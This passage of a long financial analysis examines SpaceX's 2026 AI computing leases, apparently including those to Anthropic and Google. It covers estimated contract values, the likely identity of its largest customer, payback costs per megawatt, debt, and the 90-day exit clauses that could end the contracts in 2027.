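| Amazon | $110.0 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion |
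| Microsoft | $31.4 billion |
| AMD | More than $20 billion |

The SpaceX and AMD deals together make up a fifth of the total, almost exactly the share Anthropic had not firmly committed to. SpaceX was therefore probably the largest supplier Anthropic could drop.

The June contract accounts for $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion of the $84.5 billion, depending on what Anthropic paid in the first two months. That leaves $38.25 billion to $40.75 billion for whatever the companies added later. At $1.11 billion a month, this would pay for 34 to 37 months.

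SpaceX's cloud contracts typically last three years, in the middle of that range. Thirty-six payments of $1.11 billion come to $39.96 billion, which leaves $44.54 billion of the $84.5 billion for the June contract. That agrees with the "nearly $45 billion" Bloomberg Law reported in May. A three-year contract starting on 1 December 2026 would end on 30 November 2029, and Anthropic's draft gave 2029 as the final year.

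A stronger argument comes from SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, which still gave Anthropic's fee as $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic must therefore have agreed to the additional $40 billion or so between then and late September. During that time, SpaceX announced only two new deals of roughly the right size, the July business and the September contract. Unless it signed a third that it did not announce, at least one of the two was with Anthropic.

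Which one depends partly on when Anthropic wrote the draft, and Reuters did not give a date. A draft from August could include the July business but not a contract that SpaceX signed in September.

### The $120.5 billion in the public filing

The maximum Anthropic could spend under its SpaceX agreements had risen again by 26 October, the date of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic wrote that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX.AI LLC between May and October. Under these agreements, which run into 2029, it could spend up to $120.5 billion. Forlini's Fortune article, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), gives the same total.

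In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed a fee of about $3.1 billion a month, which is $1.85 billion more than under the June terms. If the September contract is Anthropic's, it accounts for $1.11 billion of the increase, and the remaining $0.74 billion comes from a further expansion. The timing also fits, because Anthropic expected the last of its capacity in the month the September contract starts.

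The totals are harder to reconcile. The maximum rose by $36 billion between the draft and the public filing. A further enlargement of $0.74 billion a month would add about $27 billion over the 37 months from 1 December 2026 to the end of 2029, leaving nearly $9 billion unexplained.

Extending the June contract from May to December 2029 could close the gap by adding seven payments of $1.25 billion, or $8.75 billion. Using a different method, Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029, after the original end date, if it paid $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. They also say Anthropic may simply have set the maximum higher than it expected to spend.

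Anthropic had a reason to rent more computing. Its revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than for similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. This suggests that it could not get enough capacity from its regular suppliers.

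Under the enlarged contracts, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Few other companies could use and pay for so much capacity, which is another reason to suspect that SpaceX's large new deals went to an existing customer.

### Other deals that fit the same sums

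Several different deals would closely match the $84.5 billion, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The June contract leaves $38.25 billion to $40.75 billion unexplained, and the table compares four possible additions with that amount.

| Possible addition | Calculation | Amount | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September contract, for three years | 36 × $1.11 billion | $40.0 billion | Yes |
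| September contract, ending in May 2029 | 30 × $1.11 billion | $33.3 billion | No |
| July business, continued for three years | 6 × $6.7 billion | $40.2 billion | Yes |
| June contract doubled, from October 2026 to May 2029 | 32 × $1.25 billion | $40.0 billion | Yes |

The September contract fits the draft total only if it runs for about three years, which SpaceX has not confirmed. If it ended in May 2029, the June contract's original end date, that total would be at least $5 billion too high. The doubling in the last row is hypothetical, but it shows how easily an ordinary expansion could produce the same total.

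The July business is a serious alternative. The capacity starts arriving in October, and 李 described the deal as a six-month contract, but SpaceX may have counted only the months in which the customer could not leave. Six months from October end in March 2027, the same month as the initial period of one of Anthropic's agreements. If the July business is Anthropic's, it explains the October figures equally well, leaving $0.73 billion a month for further enlargement instead of $0.74 billion.

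Anthropic probably doesn't have both deals. The June contract, the July business and the September contract total $3.48 billion a month, more than the $3.1 billion Anthropic disclosed. The gap may be larger, because the July average includes the ramp-up period. Anthropic could have both only if one deal replaced part of the other, or if it negotiated a lower price on some of its capacity.

Anthropic may also have enlarged its lease in smaller steps that SpaceX never announced. If Customer B is Anthropic, it was already paying more than $1.25 billion a month on average in the third quarter. The July business and the September contract can't account for the higher payments, because the first started in October and the second in December. In that case, Anthropic must have enlarged its lease at least one other time before October, and the $84.5 billion could include that increase.

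Anthropic therefore very likely signed at least one of SpaceX's two large summer deals, but it is less certain that it signed the September one. The December delivery date points to the September contract, while the March 2027 date and the unknown age of the draft point to the July deal. Nadella's and Musk's remarks in November make two of the main alternatives less likely. Anthropic seems about 60% likely to be the September customer, and Google is perhaps the next most likely.

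If SpaceX's report for the first quarter of 2027 lists no new large customer under its own letter, the case that the unnamed customer is Anthropic will be much stronger.

### What the answer changes

The full fees from Anthropic (at its October rate), Google and Reflection AI add up to $4.17 billion a month, or about $50 billion a year. That is the total if Anthropic is the September customer. If another company signed the contract, the total is about $63 billion a year.

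The July business creates the same uncertainty. The next table gives the total for each combination, assuming that the July business continues after its first six months at the same average rate.

| Deals that belong to customers other than Anthropic | Monthly fees | Annualized value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $4.17 billion | $50.0 billion |
| September contract only | $5.28 billion | $63.4 billion |
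| July business only | $5.29 billion | $63.4 billion |
| Both | $6.40 billion | $76.8 billion |

Because the two deals are almost the same size, the total is about $63 billion if Anthropic has either one and another customer has the other. This is the most likely case. In the first row, both deals would have to fit within Anthropic's $3.1 billion, and in the last, Anthropic's large increase would have come entirely from agreements that SpaceX did not announce.

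The same reasoning narrows the estimates of how close SpaceX will come to its goal of $100 billion in annualized revenue by December. The most likely case gives a total of about $88 billion if the rest of the company stays at its second-quarter rate of $24.8 billion. SpaceX would then need about $12 billion more from Cursor and from growth at Starlink and its other businesses, compared with $25 billion if Anthropic had both deals. Both figures assume full fees in December.

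The customer's identity matters even more for how heavily SpaceX depends on Anthropic. Excluding the July business, Anthropic would provide 74% of the $50 billion if it is the September customer, and 59% of the $63 billion if it is not. In the first case, SpaceX would have to find new tenants for about three quarters of its leased capacity by value if Anthropic left. A separate September customer would already be paying more than Google does, and SpaceX could hope to lease it some of the machines Anthropic gave up.

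A new customer would also be better evidence of wide demand for SpaceX's computing. If the customer is Anthropic, most of the growth in the leasing business since June has come from one company that was short of capacity. Anthropic's choice to rent more after months of using SpaceX's machines would be a good sign about the service, but it would not show that other AI companies would pay similar prices if Anthropic's shortage ended.

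## October 2026: what the leases earn and what they cost

On 20 October 2026, SpaceX reported that its AI segment had made an operating profit for the first time. The profit was $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion, and the segment also overtook Starlink in revenue. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the results and the call with investors, gives the breakdown for July to September:

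| Segment, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (now called Super Intelligence) | $7.56 billion | $0.43 billion profit | $4.95 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | $5.25 billion | $2.37 billion profit | $3.50 billion |
| Space | $1.77 billion | $0.01 billion loss | $0.36 billion |
| Whole company | $14.58 billion | $2.79 billion profit | $8.81 billion |

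Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and certain other costs, such as paying staff in shares. It roughly measures the cash a business produces before it buys new equipment. The AI segment had higher adjusted EBITDA than Starlink but less than a fifth of its operating profit. The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA exceeded its operating profit by $4.5 billion, up from $2.4 billion a quarter earlier. Chip depreciation probably accounts for most of that gap, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may have added to it.

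SpaceX's total revenue beat analysts' forecasts by well over $1 billion, and its shares rose more than 8% in late trading (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*). Net income was $4.4 billion, about $1.6 billion more than operating profit. The difference must have come from items outside normal operations, such as interest, investment gains or taxes, so operating profit is the better measure of how the business did.

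Capital spending was $19.6 billion, more than twice the company's adjusted EBITDA. About $16.4 billion of that went to the AI segment, which spent over $2 on equipment and buildings for every dollar of its revenue. In the second quarter, SpaceX similarly burned $16 billion of cash on $7.8 billion of revenue, according to Peers's *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*.

### How much of the AI revenue is rent

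SpaceX does not publish its third-quarter leasing revenue separately. It reported $7.02 billion for "solutions and infrastructure", which combines the leases with Cursor, Grok and other services. The remaining $0.54 billion of the segment's revenue was probably almost all advertising on X.

In the second quarter, leases brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion, so the segment's other businesses brought in about $0.96 billion. If they brought in at least as much in the third quarter, leasing revenue that quarter was at most $6.6 billion. It was at least about $5 billion, because a single computing customer paid that much.

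Leasing therefore provided between 66% and 87% of the segment's revenue. The true share is probably in the middle, because the upper figure would leave no revenue from Cursor or from growth at Grok, while the lower figure excludes Google's reduced payments before October and Reflection AI's fees, which would be $450 million a quarter at the full rate.

The share of the profit that came from leasing is harder to determine. From the second quarter to the third, the segment's revenue rose by $5.0 billion and its operating result improved by $1.7 billion, or 34 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. But the segment's costs also include Grok's research and training, and chips that SpaceX has installed but not yet rented out. If SpaceX kept even half of the largest customer's rent as operating profit, the rest of the segment lost about $2.1 billion.

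### Customer B

SpaceX wrote in its quarterly report that one computing customer, "Customer B", had provided about 34.5% of its revenue, which comes to $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, according to Stanciuc.

The identification is very likely right, even though it depends on one anonymous person. No other known customer was paying SpaceX nearly enough. Google would have owed only $2.76 billion for the quarter even at its full rate, which did not start until October, and Reflection owed far less. The sum is also close to the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic bought that quarter. The two figures may largely cover the same money, because Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts at short notice, but the match could be a coincidence.

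Anthropic would then have been paying about $1.68 billion a month, a third more than the full fee in its spring contract.

The second-quarter figure can be used to estimate the reduced fee in the spring contract. Customer B provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, as The Next Web reported, or about $1.52 billion. If that was Anthropic's reduced fee for May and June, Anthropic paid about 61% of the full rate, and the original contract would be worth up to about $45.3 billion. Both estimates assume that SpaceX booked the fees as they came due, although accounting rules can spread revenue differently.

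The US government used to be SpaceX's largest customer. It provided 20.9% of revenue in 2025, according to *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips considered this a weakness because the government can end its contracts at will. The government's share was worth about $3.9 billion that year, which is less than Customer B paid in three months.

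### What executives said on the October call

In his opening remarks, Musk talked about capacity and Grok Bot, without mentioning the September contract or any other lease. Grok Bot is an AI assistant that SpaceX plans to sell to companies as a kind of virtual employee. Musk said he had never seen a product grow so fast, and that it might eventually use most of SpaceX's computing capacity.

In August Musk had expected most of the capacity to go to inference or outside customers, without saying how he would divide it between them. If Grok Bot succeeds, it will compete with the tenants for machines. He also plans a training cluster of 440,000 units of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin hardware by the end of June 2027. He hopes the cluster will help make Grok the best model, or at least a very competitive one.

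Musk said power, cooling and buildings now limit growth more than chips do. SpaceX therefore plans to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027, about twice what he was confident its new chips would need that year. This would keep expensive GPUs from sitting idle for lack of electricity, but SpaceX would have to pay for equipment it might not use for some time.

Johnsen expected SpaceX to have nearly 2.2 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of October, up from 1.7 a month earlier, although one transcript has "nearly 2", according to Cape Fear Advisors. Even at the lower figure, SpaceX would add about as much capacity in October as it did in the whole third quarter.

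SpaceX repeated its goal of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Musk said the figure could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that reaching Musk's range would take $25 to $76 of yearly revenue per watt of computing capacity, compared with about $15 in October. Google's lease brings in about $50 per watt, so at least one customer pays prices that high. But SpaceX would need enough such customers to fill a fleet several times larger, and reaching $1 trillion would take prices above Google's unless SpaceX built far more than 13 gigawatts.

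### What a lease costs SpaceX

Before it receives the first payment, SpaceX has to prepare a building, install power and cooling, and buy the servers and the network that connects them. This is its largest cost, and chips and other computing equipment account for most of it. Cape Fear Advisors put the equipment cost at Nscale, a British neocloud, at $28.1 million per megawatt and the full cost of one Nscale project at about $37 million per megawatt. For CoreWeave, it uses about $30 million per megawatt.

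Estimates of SpaceX's cost range from $22.5 million to $34.5 million per megawatt. The lower figure divides SpaceX's fourth-quarter spending forecast by the most capacity it might add in those months. The higher one divides all its AI capital spending up to September, $58.8 billion, by the 1.7 gigawatts then running. This is probably too high because some of the money went to unfinished buildings. However, the spending total leaves out some equipment, including $3.9 billion worth that SpaceX acquired through other kinds of financing in the first half of 2026.

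Depreciation depends on how long the machines stay useful, which is uncertain because new chips make old ones less valuable long before they break. H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, still rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. This suggests a GPU can earn money for at least four years, though at a much lower rent than the newest chips.

Financing is a cost even if SpaceX does not borrow. SpaceX could have spent the money from its June share sale on Starlink satellites or rockets, so a lease has to earn a return on the cash it ties up. Electricity and staff are smaller costs, at least relative to the rents customers were paying in 2026.

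### The claim that costs come back in under a month

PitchBook claims that SpaceX recovers its costs in under a month. It compares Anthropic's fee with a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, the figure in an early draft of the prospectus for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. In the version Morningstar published, PitchBook did not say whether that figure included chips.

The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt can't have included the GPUs. SpaceX listed two clusters of 110,000 GPUs each at Colossus 2, with a combined power of 430 megawatts. At that rate, the two clusters would have cost $1.16 billion, or about $5,300 per GPU. Nscale's equipment costs about $56,000 per GPU, assuming that each needs 2 kilowatts. No discount from Nvidia could explain a tenfold difference, especially if the $5,300 also had to cover the building, power and cooling.

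The industry benchmark in the same comparison, roughly $11 million per megawatt, is also far too low to include the chips, so PitchBook was comparing the price of a data center without chips to the rent for one that has them.

It also compared the draft's cost for Colossus 2 with rent that came mostly from Colossus 1, which has about two thirds of the GPUs that Anthropic rented under the spring contract. PitchBook's two results are also inconsistent. It says payback would take 2.2 months at double the cost, which implies 1.1 months at the original cost.

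If the $2.7 million figure is accurate, SpaceX still builds cheaply. It saves about $8 million per megawatt, which is a fifth of the total cost of a data center built at the benchmark price and filled with $30 million of equipment per megawatt. SpaceX can't save nearly as much on the equipment, because it buys its GPUs from Nvidia as other companies do.

### A payback example

The September contract probably covers around 300 megawatts, or 150,000 new GPUs. The following example assumes that the cluster costs $30 million per megawatt including chips, or $9 billion in total, and that all the machines run from the first day. It also assumes five-year depreciation and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling and other overhead. The second column shows the same cluster rented at $3 per GPU-hour, which SemiAnalysis used in August as a conservative neocloud rent.

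| Per month | At the September fee | At $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,110 million | $329 million |
| Depreciation | $150 million | $150 million |
| Interest, at 10% a year on the full cost | $75 million | $75 million |
| Staff, maintenance and bandwidth, at 4% of the cost a year | $30 million | $30 million |
| Electricity | $23 million | $23 million |
| Profit before tax | $832 million | $51 million |
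| Time to recover the $9 billion | 9 months | 45 months |

The payback time is the $9 billion divided by the rent left after interest, running costs and electricity. The calculation leaves out depreciation because including it would count the purchase price twice.

At the September fee, payback takes about 7 months with Cape Fear Advisors' lowest construction cost and about 11 months with its highest. If the customer negotiated a lower price and gets 370 megawatts for the same fee, payback takes about a year. These periods are all many times longer than PitchBook's, but extremely short for a data center. They are also a little longer than the roughly six months of fees SpaceX can probably count on before the customer could leave.

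Electricity costs SpaceX only 2% of the rent it receives. Doubling the price of electricity would add about a week to the payback time, which helps explain why SpaceX is willing to run gas turbines and buy mobile generators to get a site working sooner. A month's delay costs it $1.11 billion in rent, enough to pay for about four years of electricity.

The price of a GPU-hour matters far more. At the neocloud price of $3, the owner needs almost four years to recover its money, and would lose a lot if the customer left after two and nobody else rented the machines. SpaceX's low construction costs help, but most of the profit in the example comes from charging more than three times the neocloud price.

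Johnsen made a similar point about fast payback on the August call, saying that capital was becoming "almost an item that you would put otherwise in COGS", the cost of goods sold, which covers things a company buys and uses up quickly. Bavto (2026), writing for the directory Baxtel, noted that data center landlords usually judge an investment over 10 to 15 years. He objected that the executives never said which costs they counted, and that leaving out power, cooling, land or financing would make the comparison misleading.

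Bavto's objection is fair, but the example includes those costs and still gives a payback period of less than a year. Johnsen's description is reasonable for a lease at 2026 prices, but it would not fit one at $3 an hour.

### How SpaceX compares with neoclouds

SpaceX already leases out computing on a very large scale. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, reported revenue of $1.9 billion for 2024 in its IPO prospectus. SpaceX earned more than twice that from Customer B in a single quarter, though CoreWeave has grown a great deal since 2024.

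SpaceX's leasing business also depends on one customer at least as heavily as CoreWeave did in 2024, when Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue. Many investors saw that as a serious weakness. Customer B paid at least 76% of SpaceX's leasing revenue. Its share of SpaceX's total revenue was only 34.5% because that total includes Starlink and rockets. Google's full fee and the September contract should reduce Customer B's share of the leasing revenue, unless the September customer is also Anthropic.

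SpaceX has had a clearer advantage over CoreWeave on debt. CoreWeave owed about $8 billion at the end of 2024, roughly four times its yearly revenue, and had borrowed much of it against its chips and customer contracts. SpaceX's debt was $50.7 billion in 2025, according to figures from Melissa Otto of S&P Global in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). That was 2.7 times its revenue for the year. SpaceX can also pay with shares, as it did for Cursor.

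The advantage may not last. Before the third-quarter results, Otto wrote that analysts expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. They also expected capital spending of about $70 billion in 2026, but on the October call SpaceX forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone, which would bring the year's total to more than $80 billion.

SpaceX's contracts are also weaker security for a loan than CoreWeave's. Most of CoreWeave's customers have to pay for the capacity they reserved whether or not they use it, while SpaceX's customers can generally leave on 90 days' notice.

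### Musk's argument about debt markets

Musk argues that SpaceX is safer than a neocloud because it has other sources of income. He wrote on X, as Stanciuc reported, that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. If he is right, many of SpaceX's competitors can no longer borrow to build, and SpaceX can charge high rents for longer.

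Musk has an obvious interest in saying this, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers and investors, but the argument has some merit. Starlink and the space business together produced $3.9 billion of adjusted EBITDA in the third quarter, and SpaceX would still have that income if every tenant left. It had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). A pure neocloud that lost its main tenant could run out of money within months.

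But the other businesses are too small to pay for the expansion. Their $3.9 billion was less than a quarter of what SpaceX spent on AI in the same three months, and about $0.7 billion of it was left after $3.2 billion of capital spending on their own satellites, rockets and equipment. SpaceX's cash would cover less than five months of spending at the rate it forecast for the fourth quarter, if no other money came in.

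The plans for 2027 are far more expensive. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that reaching 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion that year, even at their lowest price per megawatt. At its third-quarter rate, the whole company's adjusted EBITDA is about $35 billion a year. New leases at current rents could eventually cover the difference, but SpaceX has to buy the machines before customers pay to use them. It would therefore need to borrow, sell more shares or persuade customers to pay in advance.

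Much more borrowing would weaken Musk's argument. If SpaceX owed $350 billion, third-quarter adjusted EBITDA from Starlink and the space business would cover the interest only at rates up to about 4.4%, and at that rate nothing would be left for satellites or rockets. Starlink is growing quickly and should earn much more by 2029, but AI is growing faster. The other businesses' share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 67% in the second quarter to 48% in the third.

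## November and December 2026: how long the contracts may last

Anthropic's and Google's contracts with SpaceX run into 2029, but a 90-day exit clause means both companies could leave SpaceX's data centers by the end of June 2027. The September customer probably could too. SpaceX says it asked for the clause itself.

### Where the 90-day exit came from

On 28 May 2026, eight days after SpaceX published Anthropic's fee, Musk wrote on X that the Anthropic deal "is a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* quotes the post. On 1 June he added that the companies might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

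Musk's figure of 180 days is about right, but his "thereafter" is misleading. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. The companies signed on 3 May, so either could have given notice from early August and ended the contract around 1 November, about 180 days after signing. Taken literally, Musk's wording would have allowed notice only after the 180 days, binding both sides until late January 2027. The prospectus of 20 May had mentioned the notice but no initial period, so investors saw three versions of the exit terms in just over three weeks.

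SpaceX also cited the exit clause in arguing to keep the contract's text private. On 29 May, the SEC's staff asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic agreement. Cape Fear Advisors quote SpaceX's reply of 1 June, which gave two reasons why its business was not "substantially dependent" on the agreement. SpaceX wrote that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. It also argued that a contract either side could leave on 90 days' notice was "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

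The second argument is weak. A restaurant that earns most of its money from one office building depends on that building, even though the workers can eat elsewhere tomorrow. The important question is how the business would do after the customer left, and only SpaceX's first argument addresses it. Cape Fear Advisors objected in July that a contract worth $15 billion a year was very large for a company with $18.7 billion of revenue in 2025. SpaceX's position was easier to defend on 1 June, when Anthropic had been a customer for less than a month, than in the autumn, when Customer B accounted for over a third of SpaceX's revenue.

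The SEC's question was probably routine. Deep Quarry, a Substack newsletter, counted four rounds of SEC comments on SpaceX's share sale, which is a normal number. SpaceX listed its shares eleven days after it replied and did not file the agreements.

### When each contract can end

Anthropic's terms have changed since June. According to its October registration statement, neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Anthropic did not specify the days, so the end dates in the table are ranges.

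| Contract | First notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms (since amended) | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, first agreement | January 2027 | Early April to early May 2027 |
| Anthropic, second agreement | March 2027 | End of May to end of June 2027 |
| Google | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| July business | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
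| September contract | 1 March 2027 (estimate) | 30 May 2027 (estimate) |

IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes Reflection's exit as similar to Anthropic's. Google's matters more because of its size. Musk said in November that Google wanted more capacity, but *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that Google can leave its existing contract from 2027.

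The new terms give SpaceX more certainty than the June ones did. If Anthropic has all its capacity from the start of December, it will owe about $12.4 billion by the end of March, still only about a tenth of the $120.5 billion maximum. It will also owe the second agreement's fees for at least two more months.

Anthropic's contracts with its other big cloud suppliers are much firmer. Based on figures in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it has promised Microsoft, Google and Amazon a total of at least $269 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic needs to cut its computing costs quickly, the SpaceX contract is therefore the obvious place to start.

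Investors might not hear about a termination notice immediately. Item 1.02 of Form 8-K covers terminated contracts only if they were made outside the ordinary course of business, and Item 1.01 sets the same limit for new contracts. SpaceX filed nothing under Item 1.01 when Anthropic's monthly fee more than doubled. It may not have to report a termination on Form 8-K either, although Cape Fear Advisors argued in July that it would. Nasdaq's rule on news that could move the share price would probably require some announcement if a customer this large left, but SpaceX would have more control over the timing and detail than with an 8-K.

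### What is known of the September contract's exit

SpaceX has not published the September contract's exit terms. 李 reported that Johnsen, at the conference where he announced the deal, said nearly all of SpaceX's computing contracts let either side leave after some months. Johnsen said this was because SpaceX's own AI products also need a lot of computing, and the company did not want long leases to hold them back. The new contract could be an exception, but Johnsen gave no sign that it was.

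The initial period in Anthropic's original contract was three months from the start, and the one in Google's ends three months after its full fee began. If the new contract follows the same pattern, with three months counted from 1 December, the first date for giving notice would be 1 March 2027, and the contract could end 90 days later, on 30 May.

If the three months ran from the signing in early September, the customer could give notice in December and leave in March. That start date seems unlikely, since SpaceX would have prepared a large cluster for a customer who could give notice within days of starting to use it. If the customer is Anthropic, one of its two filed dates applies, and the later one would change the estimate by a month at most.

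### Why a customer might leave

Cost is the main reason. In its amended registration statement of 2 November, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Much of that computing probably came from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier.

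Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Much of this will come through its Anthropic Direct program, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing it needs. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The chip company AMD is also due to supply Anthropic with a first gigawatt of computing capacity in the first half of 2027, around when the exit options in the SpaceX contracts begin.

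Anthropic's growth has also slowed. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second, the first time on record that the increase had shrunk. A company that is turning customers away has reason to buy extremely expensive capacity, but that reason weakens if demand grows more slowly than planned.

In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told investment bank analysts that the SpaceX contracts would not continue past the second quarter of 2027. 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026) carried the report on 12 November. The date closely fits the exit terms, because if Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, the second would end between the end of May and the end of June.

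Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take all the capacity back. A few days later, according to IT之家, he said Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted much more capacity. Both accounts are secondhand, and each helps one of the companies with investors. Anthropic went public in November and wanted investors to expect lower costs, while Musk wanted SpaceX's investors to expect steady rent. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could let the current agreements end and sign new ones for newer chips at a better price.

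### Why it might stay

Anthropic can't leave until it has somewhere else to run its models, and some of the replacement capacity may be late. Of its roughly $895 billion in commitments of all kinds, $213.8 billion is for arrangements that one side can still end or that depend on conditions not yet met, such as the supplier getting financing, a building or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, so very little of this capacity will be ready when the SpaceX contracts can first be ended.

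Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another neocloud, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers who depend on outside financing might deliver late, deliver less or charge more. If Musk is right that lenders have turned away from neoclouds, such problems are more likely and SpaceX's machines are harder to replace.

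A complete exit in the spring would also be difficult because of how much computing Anthropic would lose. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic will pay other suppliers about $45.8 billion under firm long-term commitments in the year to September 2027. SpaceX's full fee is $37.2 billion a year. Even if SpaceX charges twice as much as the others for the same computing, its machines would provide more than a quarter of the combined capacity. Giving that up within a few months could bring back the usage limits that led Anthropic to SpaceX. A partial exit, starting with the oldest or most expensive machines, is more likely.

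A customer other than Anthropic would face the same shortage. In August, SemiAnalysis described computing capacity that is both large and available soon as "remarkably scarce". Texas politics could make it scarcer. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a pause on approving new data centers, and Deutsche Bank analysts warned in early November that SpaceX's own projects in the state could be late.

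The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that if construction slowed, SpaceX could cancel Anthropic's contract and offer a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to IT之家, Musk replied that either side can end the contract, and that SpaceX would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap.

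Palihapitiya is right that SpaceX can use the exit to raise prices, but not by that much. Twice the December fee would be $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's entire revenue, which averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic would have to give up much of the capacity instead, and SpaceX would need other tenants able to pay the higher price.

### Could SpaceX easily rent the machines out again?

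The first real test of SpaceX's June claim came in late November. SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX was already offering the cluster to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU per hour, 23% below the market price for H200s.

Even after the discount, SpaceX's asking price of $5 an hour may be more than Anthropic was paying. Anthropic's original contract works out at about $3.22 an hour for each H100's worth of computing, and an H200 is a moderately improved H100. SpaceX could therefore earn more from these chips than before if it finds a customer at the asking price.

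*AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) lists several less favorable signs from the same week. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its biggest customers pay. In an index of actual rental deals, B300 prices were down 24% since mid-October and H200 prices were down 16% since early November. B200 prices had fallen about 9%, though they had risen a lot since August.

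Musk answered that only deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper. He said prices for large, tightly connected clusters were rising, and so was SpaceX's average, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported. His account fits SpaceX's price cuts, which were for small clusters. It fits the H200 offer less well, since SpaceX was asking less than the market price for 50,000 GPUs, ten times Musk's threshold. The age of the chips may explain the difference.

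More capacity is coming in 2027. JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected more advanced chips to go to the United States because new US rules stop Chinese companies from using them in Southeast Asian data centers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups that rented too many servers are trying to rent them out, so SpaceX may have to compete with those servers too.

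SpaceX's claim was reasonable for the capacity it was renting to Anthropic in June, and it probably still holds for one cluster at a time, but it is much harder to believe if several customers leave together. The known exit rights all begin between January and March 2027, and customers are most likely to use them when rents have fallen, which is also when SpaceX would get the least for the machines. Musk says Google wants to rent more, and Nadella has said Microsoft would lease from SpaceX if capacity were available. But if several customers left, both companies would know that SpaceX had many idle machines and could bargain for lower rents.

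### If the September customer left on 30 May

Suppose the September customer pays the full $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, gives notice on 1 March and leaves on 30 May 2027. SpaceX would collect six months of fees, or about $6.7 billion. If the contract was for three years, as SpaceX's typically are, the remaining 30 months would have brought in another $33.3 billion.

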